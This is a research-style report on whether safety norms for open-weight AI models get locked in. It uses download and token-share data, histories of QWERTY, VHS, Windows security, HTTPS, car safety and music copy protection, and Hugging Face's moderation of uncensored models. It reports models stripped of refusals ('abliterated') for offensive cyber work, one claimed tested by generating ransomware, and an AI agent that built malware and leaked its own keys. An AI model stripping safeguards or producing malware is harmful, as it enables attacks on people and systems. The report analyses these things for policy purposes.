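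Concentration began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of downloads of models less than a year old, and Chinese developers as a group narrowly overtook American ones.

The decline of Google, Meta and OpenAI counts against lock-in to a developer, but less strongly than it might seem. People who downloaded Stable Diffusion in 2022 wanted to generate images, which Google's text classifiers couldn't do, so they hadn't necessarily abandoned Google. Longpre and colleagues also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, which excluded anyone who stayed with an old model. In a revised version of the paper, they repeated the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. Concentration still fell and then rose, but without a limit, old models such as Google's BERT had a much larger share.

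Comparing language models with one another is a better test because they compete for the same work. Lambert and Brand tracked each model family's share of the new derivatives uploaded to the Hub each month.

| Family | Highest share of new derivatives | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 57% (December 2023) | At most 4% |
| Llama | 44% (August 2024) | 11% |
| Qwen | 69% (February 2026) | 69% |

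(Mistral's last figure is an upper limit because 4% is the share of all European developers.)

Qwen had only 1% of new derivatives in January 2024. If an early lead decided the outcome, Mistral would have won. Derivatives are the most likely source of a network effect favouring one model family, but Mistral and then Llama lost their lead while they had the most recent derivatives to build on.

Llama and Google's Gemma still each accounted for about 10% of new derivatives in the year to March 2026, despite few new releases. Some developers evidently stay with a model family they know, but too few to keep it in the lead.

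Qwen's lead has continued to grow. The Hub recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research.

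Qwen's lead could be the start of lock-in, but a simpler explanation is that Alibaba has often released good models in many sizes, which gives newcomers reasons to choose Qwen regardless of its past popularity. A real test of lock-in would be whether users stayed with Qwen if Alibaba fell behind, as Meta did. Lambert (2026) warns in *How big is the open model economy today?* that measurements of open-model adoption are still "incredibly imprecise", but Qwen's lead is large enough that even sizeable errors would not erase it.

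High concentration of downloads isn't evidence of lock-in either. According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of the models on the Hub account for 99.2% of downloads, but a different 1.5% could lead each year.

### Turnover on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers can reach hundreds of models through one service, so they can switch between them easily. Lock-in should be weaker there than among companies that run models themselves.

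DeepSeek's V3 and R1 once served more than half of the tokens that went to open models on the platform, according to *State of AI*. By late 2025 no single open model had more than 25%, and five to seven models shared most of the traffic. The study dates DeepSeek's dominance to late 2024, which can't be right, because R1 came out in January 2025. Lambert and Brand's figures, which cover the ten most used open models each month, give a more plausible timeline:

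| Month | Share of tokens among the ten most used open models |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Meta peaks at 37.4% |
| June 2025 | DeepSeek's V3 and R1 reach 75.6% |
| August 2025 | Meta has no model in the top ten |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek has 31.1% and Xiaomi 27.2% |

Meta fell from its peak to nothing in seven months. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, got its 27.2% with a model it had released only in December.

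The lead kept changing in 2026. The investor Tunguz describes it moving from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi models, and later launches from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent changed the rankings again. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and Tencent's Hy4 preview came out two days apart in August, and figures from Interconnects show that each had ranked first on OpenRouter by mid-September.

By the end of the year, DeepSeek was dominant again. On November 23, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that two of its models had ranked first and second for five weeks. In the week to December 7, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 77.8 trillion tokens, six times as many as the next model, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. That is nearly a third of the 250 trillion tokens that all models on the platform, open and closed, processed in the last full week of November.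 The 2025 finding that no open model had more than a quarter of open-model tokens is therefore almost certainly out of date.

DeepSeek came back with a new model after its share had fallen a long way, so its return may not mean that its earlier customers were loyal. Its lead may not be very secure, since the new model's traffic fell by 28% in a single week. Automated agents sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), so a few large customers might be able to shift the rankings by changing their agents' settings.

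Most of this traffic is also new. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025, less than a fortieth of the weekly total a year later. The changing shares therefore reflect what people chose for new work more than whether existing customers switched their old systems. This is still a fair test of lock-in, which is supposed to draw newcomers to the leading family, because newcomers on OpenRouter often chose a different one.

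### Early users who stay longer

*State of AI* also looked at individual users and found more persistence. It grouped users by the month in which they first used a model, then calculated the share of each group that used it again in each later month. Someone who stopped for a month and came back counted as active again.

Most monthly groups of new users shrank quickly, but a few early ones did not. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher rate than for later groups. For GPT-4o Mini, only the group that started in July 2024, when the model launched, lasted.

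The study calls this the "Cinderella Glass Slipper" effect. Some customers have a task that no existing model can do well. When a new model can, they build their software and routines around it, and then have little reason to switch to a rival that is only slightly better. People who arrive later already have several models that can do the work, so they try one and then switch to another.

All three of these models are closed. Among open models, every group of Llama 4 Maverick users left quickly. DeepSeek's models were heavily used but had no stable early group. Some people who left did come back. For example, use of R1 among people who started in April 2025 rose again around the third month. The study suggests that the returning users had tried other models and found DeepSeek suited them better.

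The glass slipper is a plausible explanation, but the study can't confirm it because its data don't show whether the loyal users had found a model for a task that earlier ones couldn't do. A model's first users may simply be more committed than later ones. The data also end in November 2025, so few if any later groups had reached a fifth month, and the comparison must depend largely on shorter periods. But the figures may understate loyalty to a family, because a customer who moves from one Claude model to its successor counts as having left.

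Even if the explanation is right, this lock-in differs from the kind that could entrench weak safety norms across the market. These users stay because changing their own systems is hard, and their loyalty did not make later users stay. This lock-in also doesn't favour loosely restricted models. The most loyal groups used closed models, whose developers can screen requests with external filters. These groups probably stayed because of what the models could do, but the filters didn't drive them away.

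### Hosts, formats and programs

The Hugging Face Hub has been the main site for sharing open models since 2019. It remained so as the most popular models changed from text classifiers to image generators and then to chatbots, and as the leading language model family changed from Mistral to Llama to Qwen. The Hub is still growing. It had 2.43 million public models in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research.

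Network effects probably help the Hub keep its lead, because developers upload models where users will look for them and users go where the models are. People can also use other sites, such as China's ModelScope, but a rival would have to attract both groups at once. The Hub's long lead doesn't prove that users are stuck with it, and they may stay because it is a good service. Still, the Hub fits the description of lock-in much better than any model family does.

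The accounts that repackage models are also important, but they change more often. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. That was more than DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) had through their own accounts. Of the ten most downloaded models created in that year, only three were original releases, all from DeepSeek. The others were copies or conversions of existing models.

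Users have little reason to stay with a particular repackager, since anyone can make a quantized copy of the same model. Only three of the ten accounts with the most downloads over the whole period from 2020 were also in the top ten for models created in the final year. One that dropped out, sd-concepts-library, had shared thousands of small add-ons for Stable Diffusion. Users still need repackaged models, and by 2026 Unsloth had become one of the Hub's largest sources of derivatives.

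There is less evidence on whether users stay with the same file formats and programs for running models. The accounts lmstudio-community, mlx-community and comfy are popular, which suggests that many people rely on LM Studio, Apple's MLX software and the image tool ComfyUI. None of the adoption studies follows users of these programs over time, so it is unclear how long people stay with them. People who keep using LM Studio can still switch models, for example from Llama to Qwen.

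An old model can also stay in use long after better ones appear because software still uses it as a component. A converted copy of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with text, was among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025. Components like CLIP don't answer questions or follow instructions, so they have no refusals to pass on.

### Do these layers favour less restricted models?

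File formats and repackaging mostly favor neither safety-trained nor uncensored models. A quantized copy of Gemma keeps its refusal training and any effects of data filtering, because both are in the weights. The same tools work equally well on uncensored models.

Sites and programs that list models have more influence over which models people use, because people tend to choose what is easy to install. Ollama's library helped make the uncensored Dolphin models popular, whereas OpenRouter listed almost no uncensored models in 2025. Whether a service helps uncensored models spread depends on what it decides to offer, not on the format or the software.

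Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the clearest case of users staying with a less restricted model. Longpre and colleagues report that, almost three years after its release, two re-uploaded copies accounted for 2.4% and 1.1% of downloads of models created in the latest year. Together, the copies had more downloads than DeepSeek's R1, the most downloaded single model on their list.

Stable Diffusion version 1 has tens of thousands of fine-tunes that don't work with later versions, so people who depend on them have to keep using it, as the lock-in argument predicts. Stability AI's later filtering did not change what images version 1 could generate.

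But the lack of filtering may not be the main reason people kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model is small enough to run on cheap computers, and some of its downloads are probably automatic. It also didn't stop newer models from becoming popular, including SDXL, whose training data Stability AI probably filtered. An old unfiltered model can therefore keep a community of users for years without setting the standard for later models.

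### What fine-tunes inherit

Safety norms could also weaken as people modify models, whichever model family leads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined this using 1.86 million models on the Hub. It built family trees by linking fine-tunes to the models they came from, and compared features such as the licence, the supported languages and the model card (the page describing a model).

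Fine-tunes tended to have looser licences than the models they were based on. Their developers often replaced a restrictive commercial licence with a permissive one, or with a "copyleft" licence, which lets people modify a model if they share the result on the same terms. Many of these changes violated the original licence. The original restrictions may still apply legally, but someone who reads only the fine-tune's page might never learn about them.

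Model cards also became shorter, and more of them relied on templates or automatically generated text, so a developer's warnings and safety test results could easily get lost. This is evidence that documentation gets worse downstream, but it doesn't show that models become more dangerous, because Laufer and colleagues studied labels and descriptions and didn't test whether the fine-tunes still refused harmful requests. The small Gemma experiment by Hawkins and colleagues suggests that some safety training can disappear too, since ordinary fine-tuning made toxic answers more common.

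Two fine-tunes of the same model tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the original. If people simply copied the original developer, each fine-tune should most resemble its parent. A likely explanation is that people who make fine-tunes share habits and tools, such as programs that fill in model cards. If so, the defaults in those tools and the information the Hub asks uploaders to provide could affect downstream documentation more than the choice of model family does.

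Longpre and colleagues' download data show a similar change in licences, although the data cover popular models of all kinds. Models with no documented licence had nearly twice the share of downloads in 2025 as in the period up to 2022, while the share for models with an acceptable-use policy fell by about a third from 2023. But gated models gained share, so not every safety feature became less common.

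Weak safety norms might also spread from one developer to another. A commenter on Interconnects says that Chinese models are "a bit less safe" than similar Western ones on several benchmarks. The commenter also says that frequent open releases have made developers more willing to release their own models, because they can tell themselves that Qwen's model is less safe than theirs. If this is common, weak norms could persist even if Qwen lost its lead. This is one observer's impression, though, and the adoption data can't show why developers release models.

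The Hub shows the strongest signs of lock-in of all these layers. Language model families show little so far, although Qwen's growing lead could change that. Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that a group of users can stay with one model for years. The Hub hosts both strict and uncensored models, so its lasting position doesn't by itself favour either kind. But its rules on what people can upload and how they must label it could affect safety norms for longer than any one model family's early success.

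## Safety and security in earlier standards battles

Open-weight language models have been popular only since 2023, which is too short a time to show whether a weak safety norm would last. Some older technologies had weak safety or security for decades, and their histories show why it lasted and what ended it.

The QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder had little to do with safety, but they are the usual examples of lock-in.

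### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the QWERTY keyboard to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington had nearly finished the layout by the end of 1873.

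QWERTY's early lead was tiny, with only about 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon sold typewriters without the arms that jammed. Some of these had a more sensible layout called "Ideal", whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

Remington's QWERTY layout won because of touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and whose inventors designed it for Remington's keyboard. Employers then had a reason to buy the machines typists knew, which gave typists a reason to learn that layout. Changing a machine's keys was cheaper than retraining a typist, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

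Economists disagree about whether this left people with a worse keyboard. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute that Dvorak is better. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory markets that the economists Hossain and Morgan ran in 2009 to see whether people would stay with an inferior product. They found no case in which people did, and concluded that the danger was mostly "in the minds of theorists". But a laboratory session can't reproduce a skill that takes months to learn and is shared by a whole profession.

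QWERTY lasted because typists had learned it. Open-weight models have no close equivalent to that skill, because someone who has learned to use Llama can use Qwen almost immediately. Lock-in can also favour the more careful option. Sholes chose the QWERTY layout to guard against jams, and it stayed in use after the typewriters that jammed were gone.

### VHS and Betamax

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in Japan in April 1975, 18 months before JVC released VHS. Neither machine could play the other's cassettes. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, give each format's share of the two formats' combined production:

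| Year | Betamax | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 100% | 0% |
| 1976 | 61% | 39% |
| 1977 | 56% | 44% |
| 1978 | 40% | 60% |
| 1980 | 34% | 66% |
| 1984 | 20% | 80% |
| 1988 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Betamax had an early lead over VHS but lost, which Cusumano and colleagues attribute mainly to the alliances JVC made. Sony refused to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names, and it turned Hitachi away in 1975. JVC supplied Hitachi and others, and let its partners help develop the format. By 1978 the VHS manufacturers had about two thirds of Japan's production capacity.

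Playing time also mattered. The first Betamax recorded for one hour and the first VHS machine for two. Sony caught up within five months, but the American company RCA then asked JVC's parent company, Matsushita, for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and got VHS to four hours in two months. Sony didn't match that until March 1979.

Network effects did help VHS later. In the 1980s rental shops stocked more tapes in the leading format, which gave people another reason to buy it. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won anyway. *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (Park, 2004) simulated the American contest and found no critical mass that would have made a format's lead irreversible. Sony began making VHS machines in 1988, according to the American National Standards Institute.

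Betamax is also a poor example of a better product losing. Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, puts Betamax's horizontal resolution at 250 lines, compared with 240 for VHS. That small advantage disappeared when Sony doubled the recording time.

A popular story says that Betamax lost because Sony banned pornography. If true, it would be a precedent for the claim that restrictions reduce adoption. Pornography was important to the early market for recorded tapes. American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* reports research by the historian Jonathan Coopersmith, who found that explicit tapes reached shops in 1977, a year before regular Hollywood films. Over the next few years, explicit tapes made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold.

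Few people were buying prerecorded tapes when VHS took the lead in 1978. In the late 1970s, three quarters of American video recorder owners had bought none, according to Cusumano and colleagues. Most people wanted a recorder to record television programmes and watch them later.

Betamax owners could also get pornography. Hall notes that Sony sold machines and blank tapes and had no control over what other companies recorded on them. He suspects the story that Betamax owners couldn't get it began with Sony's refusal to copy adult films at its own duplication plants, though other plants could. A speaker quoted in Computerwoche's *Porn industry may be decider in Blu-ray, HD DVD battle* recalled that the adult industry had released films on both VHS and Betamax.

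Pornography may have helped home video as a whole. Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech* discusses a book by Patchen Barss, who argues that buyers of pornography kept the industry going by paying high prices for machines and tapes when fewer than 1% of American households had a recorder.

Sony's policy resembles an access restriction on one copy of an open-weight model when other people host the same file without one, so it can't show how a real ban would have affected sales. The change in the audience is a more useful comparison. By the mid-1980s, explicit films had fallen to under a quarter of recorded tapes sold, because many more people had started buying other films. Hobbyists who want uncensored models could likewise be a large share of an early market and a much smaller share later.

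### Windows before and after 2002

Microsoft Windows is a better test, because it became dominant with weak security. Anderson argued that this happened because Microsoft needed application developers, and strict security got in their way. Microsoft maintained that there was a trade-off between very tight security and ease of use, according to CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security*.

Christopher Budd joined Microsoft's security response team in April 2001. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), he recalls that security was such a low priority that his team belonged to the marketing group for Windows Server. Other groups often resisted fixing flaws, and his colleagues kept a list of the usual excuses, such as "It's just a theoretical issue".

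In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, attacked Microsoft's products. Some customers began to reconsider using its web server, a security specialist recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all employees in a memo that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces the memo in full. Gates gave a commercial reason. Microsoft wanted businesses to rely on its new internet services, and he thought they wouldn't unless they trusted its software.

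By then, Windows ran on about 90% of the world's computers, by Budd's estimate. It had won despite weak security, though nobody has shown that stronger security would have made it lose. The weak security didn't last. Microsoft's incentives changed once it had won the platform contest and its customers were suffering from attacks.

The change took years. Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, did even more damage in 2002–2004. In August 2004, nine years after the release of Windows 95, Microsoft released a large free update, Windows XP Service Pack 2. *Changes to Functionality in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (Andersen and Abella, 2004) explains that the update turned on the firewall by default and closed unused network ports.

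Microsoft knew its Windows XP Service Pack 2 update would cause trouble for some users. It normally worked hard to keep old programs running, but Seltzer (2004) observed in *Boo Hoo Hoo for Victims of XP SP2* that this time compatibility had to suffer for security. Microsoft's *Application Compatibility Testing and Mitigation Guide for Windows XP Service Pack 2* advised companies to look for problems before installing the update everywhere.

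Later versions of Windows had far fewer infections. According to eWeek, in the second half of 2009 Microsoft's malware removal tool cleaned 21.7 computers per 1,000 scans on Windows XP with only the first service pack, compared with 1.4 on the 64-bit versions of Windows 7 and an updated Windows Vista. People who had ignored a major update for five years were probably careless in other ways too, so the difference exaggerates the benefit of the newer software.

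Microsoft also learned how much interruption users would accept. Vista introduced User Account Control, which asks for permission before a program changes the system. Fathi, who was then in charge of developing the core of Windows, published the results in *User Account Control* in 2008. At first, users saw a prompt in half of their sessions. They approved about 90% of the prompts, and in one laboratory study only 13% of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared. Some experienced users turned the feature off. One person complained about having to confirm what they had "just told the computer to do", a complaint similar to Hartford's objection to refusals.

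But the prompts also changed other companies' software. Many programs had unnecessarily required full control of the computer, and their makers now had a reason to fix this. The number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, and the share of sessions with a prompt fell to a third. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that the company kept the feature and made the prompts less frequent in Windows 7.

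An open-weight developer can respond to complaints about over-refusal in the same way, by keeping the safeguard and making it more precise. But it has much less power over application developers than Microsoft had. Companies that sold Windows software had to adapt to Vista or annoy their customers, while a company that builds on Gemma can remove the refusals or use another model.

### Encryption on the web

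HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, has existed since the mid-1990s. Without HTTPS, someone on the same network can read a page or replace it with a harmful one. Yet most page loads remained unencrypted for about two decades.

Few people preferred unencrypted web pages. But site owners had to obtain a certificate, which usually cost money, and then move their sites to HTTPS, while much of the benefit went to visitors. Google (2016) said the difficulty of moving sites had held back HTTPS adoption for several years.

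Data from Firefox and Chrome show how quickly this changed. The Firefox figures come from BetaNews' *HTTPS now protects half of all web traffic* (2017) and Slashdot's *EFF Applauds 'Massive Change' to HTTPS* (2017), and the later Chrome figures from Google (2025).

| Date | Firefox page loads over HTTPS | Chrome page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 38% (October) | 30–45% |
| November 2016 | About 50% | Over 50% (desktop) |
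| February 2017 | 53% | 55% (Windows) |
| End of 2017 | 66% | Higher than Firefox |
| Around 2020 | No figure | 95–99% |
| 2025 | No figure | Little change since 2020 |

These figures give large sites the most weight, because people visit them more often. Small sites may have taken longer to change.

Cheaper and easier encryption came first. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that opened to the public in December 2015, gives certificates away and automates their installation. It had issued about 28 million by the start of 2017 and over 177 million by the end of that year. WordPress.com, Shopify, Squarespace and other hosting companies turned on HTTPS for all the sites they hosted, without the owners having to do anything, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (Price, 2016).

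Browser makers then pressed the remaining sites to encrypt. Chrome began labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure" in 2018 and tried HTTPS first for addresses typed into its address bar from 2021, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025). HTTPS had already passed 50% before the 2018 label, so the label can't explain the first half of the rise, although Chrome had marked some login pages since early 2017. The 2018 label probably helped with the second half. Thompson, Acer and colleagues announced in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that from October 2026 Chrome would ask users before their first visit to any unencrypted public site.

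A weak norm that had lasted twenty years disappeared in about five, once the safe option was free and the companies that controlled the defaults had adopted it. But encryption, unlike refusals, lets users do everything they could do before, and most never notice the difference. Among the safety features of open-weight models, narrow data filtering comes closest to this, since it removes knowledge that few users want. A filter that a hosting company switches on for all its customers could also spread this way if it rarely blocked legitimate requests.

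### Car safety

In 1956 Ford heavily advertised a set of safety features it called Lifeguard Design. Every car came with stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce chest injuries to the driver, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell".

The sales evidence is much weaker than the saying suggests. Ford's production fell 3%, from about 1.45 million cars in the 1955 model year to 1.41 million in 1956, while Chevrolet's fell 8%, from about 1.70 million to 1.57 million. Chevrolet was already ahead before the campaign, and Ford narrowed the gap during it. These figures can't show whether the campaign helped Ford, because the whole market shrank in 1956 and the two companies' cars also differed in style, price and performance. But they make it unlikely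 that safety features drove away many buyers.

The industry's belief still affected what it sold. Ford soon went back to emphasising style and power, and for several years American manufacturers mostly offered seat belts as an extra. Developers of open-weight models could make a similar mistake. If they believe that Stable Diffusion 2.0 failed because of its filter, they may avoid filtering even if the text encoder contributed more to the failure.

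Congress ended the voluntary approach in 1966, after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and Senate hearings made car safety a national issue. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act allowed the federal government to set minimum standards for every new car. From 1968 these standards required seat belts, so manufacturers could no longer save money by leaving them out.

Drivers could still ignore the belts, and most did until states began to require their use in the mid-1980s. Regulators had tried a stricter method in the 1974 model year, when many new cars wouldn't start until the people in front had buckled up. Some drivers disconnected the system, and others complained to their representatives. Congress banned the requirement within about a year but left the belts in place, which suggests that people objected more to a car that wouldn't start than to safety equipment.

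Crash ratings gave manufacturers a commercial reason to go beyond the minimum. The federal government began publishing crash test results for individual car models in 1979, and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a tougher test in 1995. Manufacturers now advertise good results, so they evidently expect some buyers to care. A buyer in 1956 had to take Ford's word for the benefits of Lifeguard Design. Someone choosing an open-weight model today is in a similar position, because few independent measurements of safety are as easy to compare as crash ratings.

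### Music copy protection

Copy protection on music is in one respect the closest precedent for refusal training, because it restricted the paying customer to protect someone else. When Apple opened the iTunes Store in 2003, record companies insisted on protected files to limit piracy. The songs played only on a few computers that the customer had authorised, and the only portable player that could play them was Apple's iPod.

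The restriction couldn't stop piracy, because the same songs were sold on CDs without it. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, made this point in an open letter in February 2007, writing that record companies had sold over 20 billion songs on unprotected CDs the year before, compared with fewer than 2 billion protected songs online. Anyone could copy a CD to a computer and share the files, so the protection mostly inconvenienced people who had paid. Jobs had an interest in saying so, because European consumer authorities were pressing Apple to let its songs play on rival devices.

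EMI began selling songs without copy protection through iTunes later in 2007, and Amazon opened a store that sold only unprotected songs. The less restricted product won after about six years, when Apple removed copy protection from the other major record companies' songs in 2009.

Record companies dropped copy protection partly because it annoyed customers, but also because it tied people's music collections to the iPod, which gave Apple power over the companies. They had an interest in helping Amazon compete, and unprotected files were the simplest way to sell music that would play on an iPod without Apple's permission.

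Restrictions later returned with streaming services such as Spotify, which let subscribers play millions of songs but not keep unprotected copies. People put up with this because the service is cheap and convenient, much as they use closed AI models with filters they can't remove. Downloaded weights are more like the music files that people bought and kept on their own computers. Restrictions were harder to sustain on those files, which people expected to use as they liked.

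### How the cases compare with open-weight models

Famous cases aren't a representative sample, because people rarely write histories of contests that the safer product won easily. The differences between these cases still help explain why some weak norms ended and some restrictions failed.

| Case | Whom the feature protected | Could people add it later? | Did one body control the default? | Closest parallel in open-weight models |
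|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Typists, from jams | Manufacturers could easily change the keys, but typists had to retrain | No | Skills and tools that suit one model family |
| VHS and Betamax | Nobody's safety was at stake | Not applicable | No, each format had its own group of manufacturers | A gated model with ungated copies elsewhere |
| Windows security | Owners and other internet users | Yes, through updates | Yes, Microsoft | Refusal training in an official release |
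| Web encryption | Mainly visitors to a site | Yes, one site at a time | No, but a few browser makers and hosts had great influence | A filter that a host turns on for everyone |
| Car safety | Mainly the people in the car | Belts could be added, but a stronger body needed a new design | Yes in the US, the federal government after 1966 | Belts resemble external filters, and a car's structure resembles data filtering |
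| Music copy protection | Record companies | Not for songs already on CDs | No, but a few record companies and stores had great influence | Refusal training and licence terms |

Buyers had a reason to want safety and security features that protected them. Microsoft's customers threatened to leave over computer worms, and car buyers could eventually use safety ratings to compare cars. Record companies' customers had no reason to want copy protection because they gained nothing from it. Similarly, a company's customers have more reason to want an AI model's refusals when these protect them than when they prevent misuse by strangers, as copy protection did.

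Web encryption is a partial exception, since site owners adopted it largely for their visitors' benefit. They did so when it cost them almost nothing and browsers had begun warning visitors about sites without it. Protection for other people can therefore become normal without much demand from those who install it, but in this case it needed both conditions.

Weak norms were also easier to correct when people could add the missing feature to products already in use. Microsoft sent a firewall to existing Windows computers, and web hosts encrypted sites that had been running for years. Car makers could fit seat belts to existing cars fairly easily, but they couldn't strengthen the bodies of those cars and had to wait decades for owners to replace them. Similarly, people can add external filters to an open-weight model already in use, but developers have to filter the data before training. Users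 replace models much faster than cars, though, so even a mistake in the training data may affect most users for only a year or two.

The main exception is people who want the old version. The owner of a 1955 Ford gained little by refusing a safer replacement, and the car eventually wore out. Model weights don't degrade with use, and someone who wants a model for fraud will keep the unfiltered one for as long as it works.

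The speed of change depended most on control of the default. One company could turn on a firewall for most of the world's personal computers, and one law could require seat belts in every new American car. No one has comparable control over open-weight models, because repackagers and hosts can distribute versions that differ from the developer's official release.

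## Who sets safety norms for open models

Developers, hosts, large customers and governments each control part of what people can easily download. Some people think none of them can maintain a norm that users dislike, because users who can't get a model from one site or country will get it from another. Others think most users take whatever is easy to find, so hosts, large customers and governments can set the norm even if many users would prefer models with fewer restrictions.

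These views lead to different predictions about what happens when the rules change but demand doesn't. If users set the norm, a banned model should soon be as popular somewhere else as it was before the ban. If hosts and governments set it, many users can be expected to settle for the models that are still available.

### What the Hugging Face Hub allows

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to computer systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The wording comes from *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. An uncensored model may write malware for anyone who asks, but Stokel-Walker points out that it wasn't necessarily designed to do so. Hugging Face therefore has to judge a model's purpose, often from little more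 than the uploader's description.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that an account called Audnai had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up Audnai's other models, including another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users can download after accepting some conditions. A different account, dealignai, describes its own GLM-5.3 as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claims to have tested it by generating ransomware. That model was still on the Hub in November. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

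Uncensored models can do more harm now than the first ones could in 2023. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once researchers removed its safeguards. But security teams need help with exploits too, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks that offering everyone a model with them already removed is different.

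Hugging Face acts more decisively against malware that targets its users. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an account that uploaded fake models containing a program to steal passwords and keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. Malware is easier to identify than a harmful purpose. A partner company scans models for it, according to the Australian online safety regulator's guide to Hugging Face. The people at risk from malware are also Hugging Face's customers, whereas the people harmed by uncensored models usually are not.

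Image tools show the same weakness. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's tests of the nine top image tools on Hugging Face. Seven of them would undress a woman when plainly asked. Only 3% of tools, evidently from a larger sample, had any moderation.

Hugging Face has long preferred to let its users sort out problems. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company made consent a core value but said it would step into conflicts between users and model makers "only when necessary". Anyone who reports a model starts a public discussion, according to its *Moderation*.

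The company could do much more without changing its rules. Its policy lets it moderate new kinds of content when developments in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. ConductAtlas also lists unranking, which would presumably make a model harder to find, as an alternative to removal.

Some of Hugging Face's content policy probably comes from law rather than user demand. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a clause that requires uploaders to reduce the risk that their models could generate child abuse or pro-terror material, and lists it as a duty on Australian users. The policy also lets people who disagree with a removal go to a certified dispute body, a right that the EU's Digital Services Act created.

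On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised to keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and said developers wouldn't need Nvidia's chips to use the site. The effect on uncensored models is hard to predict. Nvidia gains from a wide choice of models because people run all kinds of them on its chips. But it also sells to governments and large companies, and a scandal could cost it far more than it would have cost Hugging Face alone.

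ModelScope, the Chinese counterpart run by Alibaba, has less freedom because Chinese rules restrict uncensored models on the site and make companies responsible for illegal content, including political content, that their public AI services produce. These restrictions apply only to the site itself, so people can still modify Chinese models and share them elsewhere. The GLM-5.3 versions from Audnai and dealignai, for example, are altered copies of a Chinese model hosted on an American company's site.

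### Whether removing models reduces the supply

In the best test so far, Civitai's payment processors had more influence on its rules than its users did. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the site banned models designed to recreate real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Users clearly wanted these models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 15% were add-ons for reproducing a real person's likeness.

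Users began organising on the chat service Discord to save the models before Civitai deleted them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai removed at least 50,000 models, and that over 5,000 of them reappeared on the Hugging Face Hub. Their new names were often as vague as "Test model", so people couldn't find them by searching the Hub for a celebrity's name and had to use a separate website that the archivists had built.

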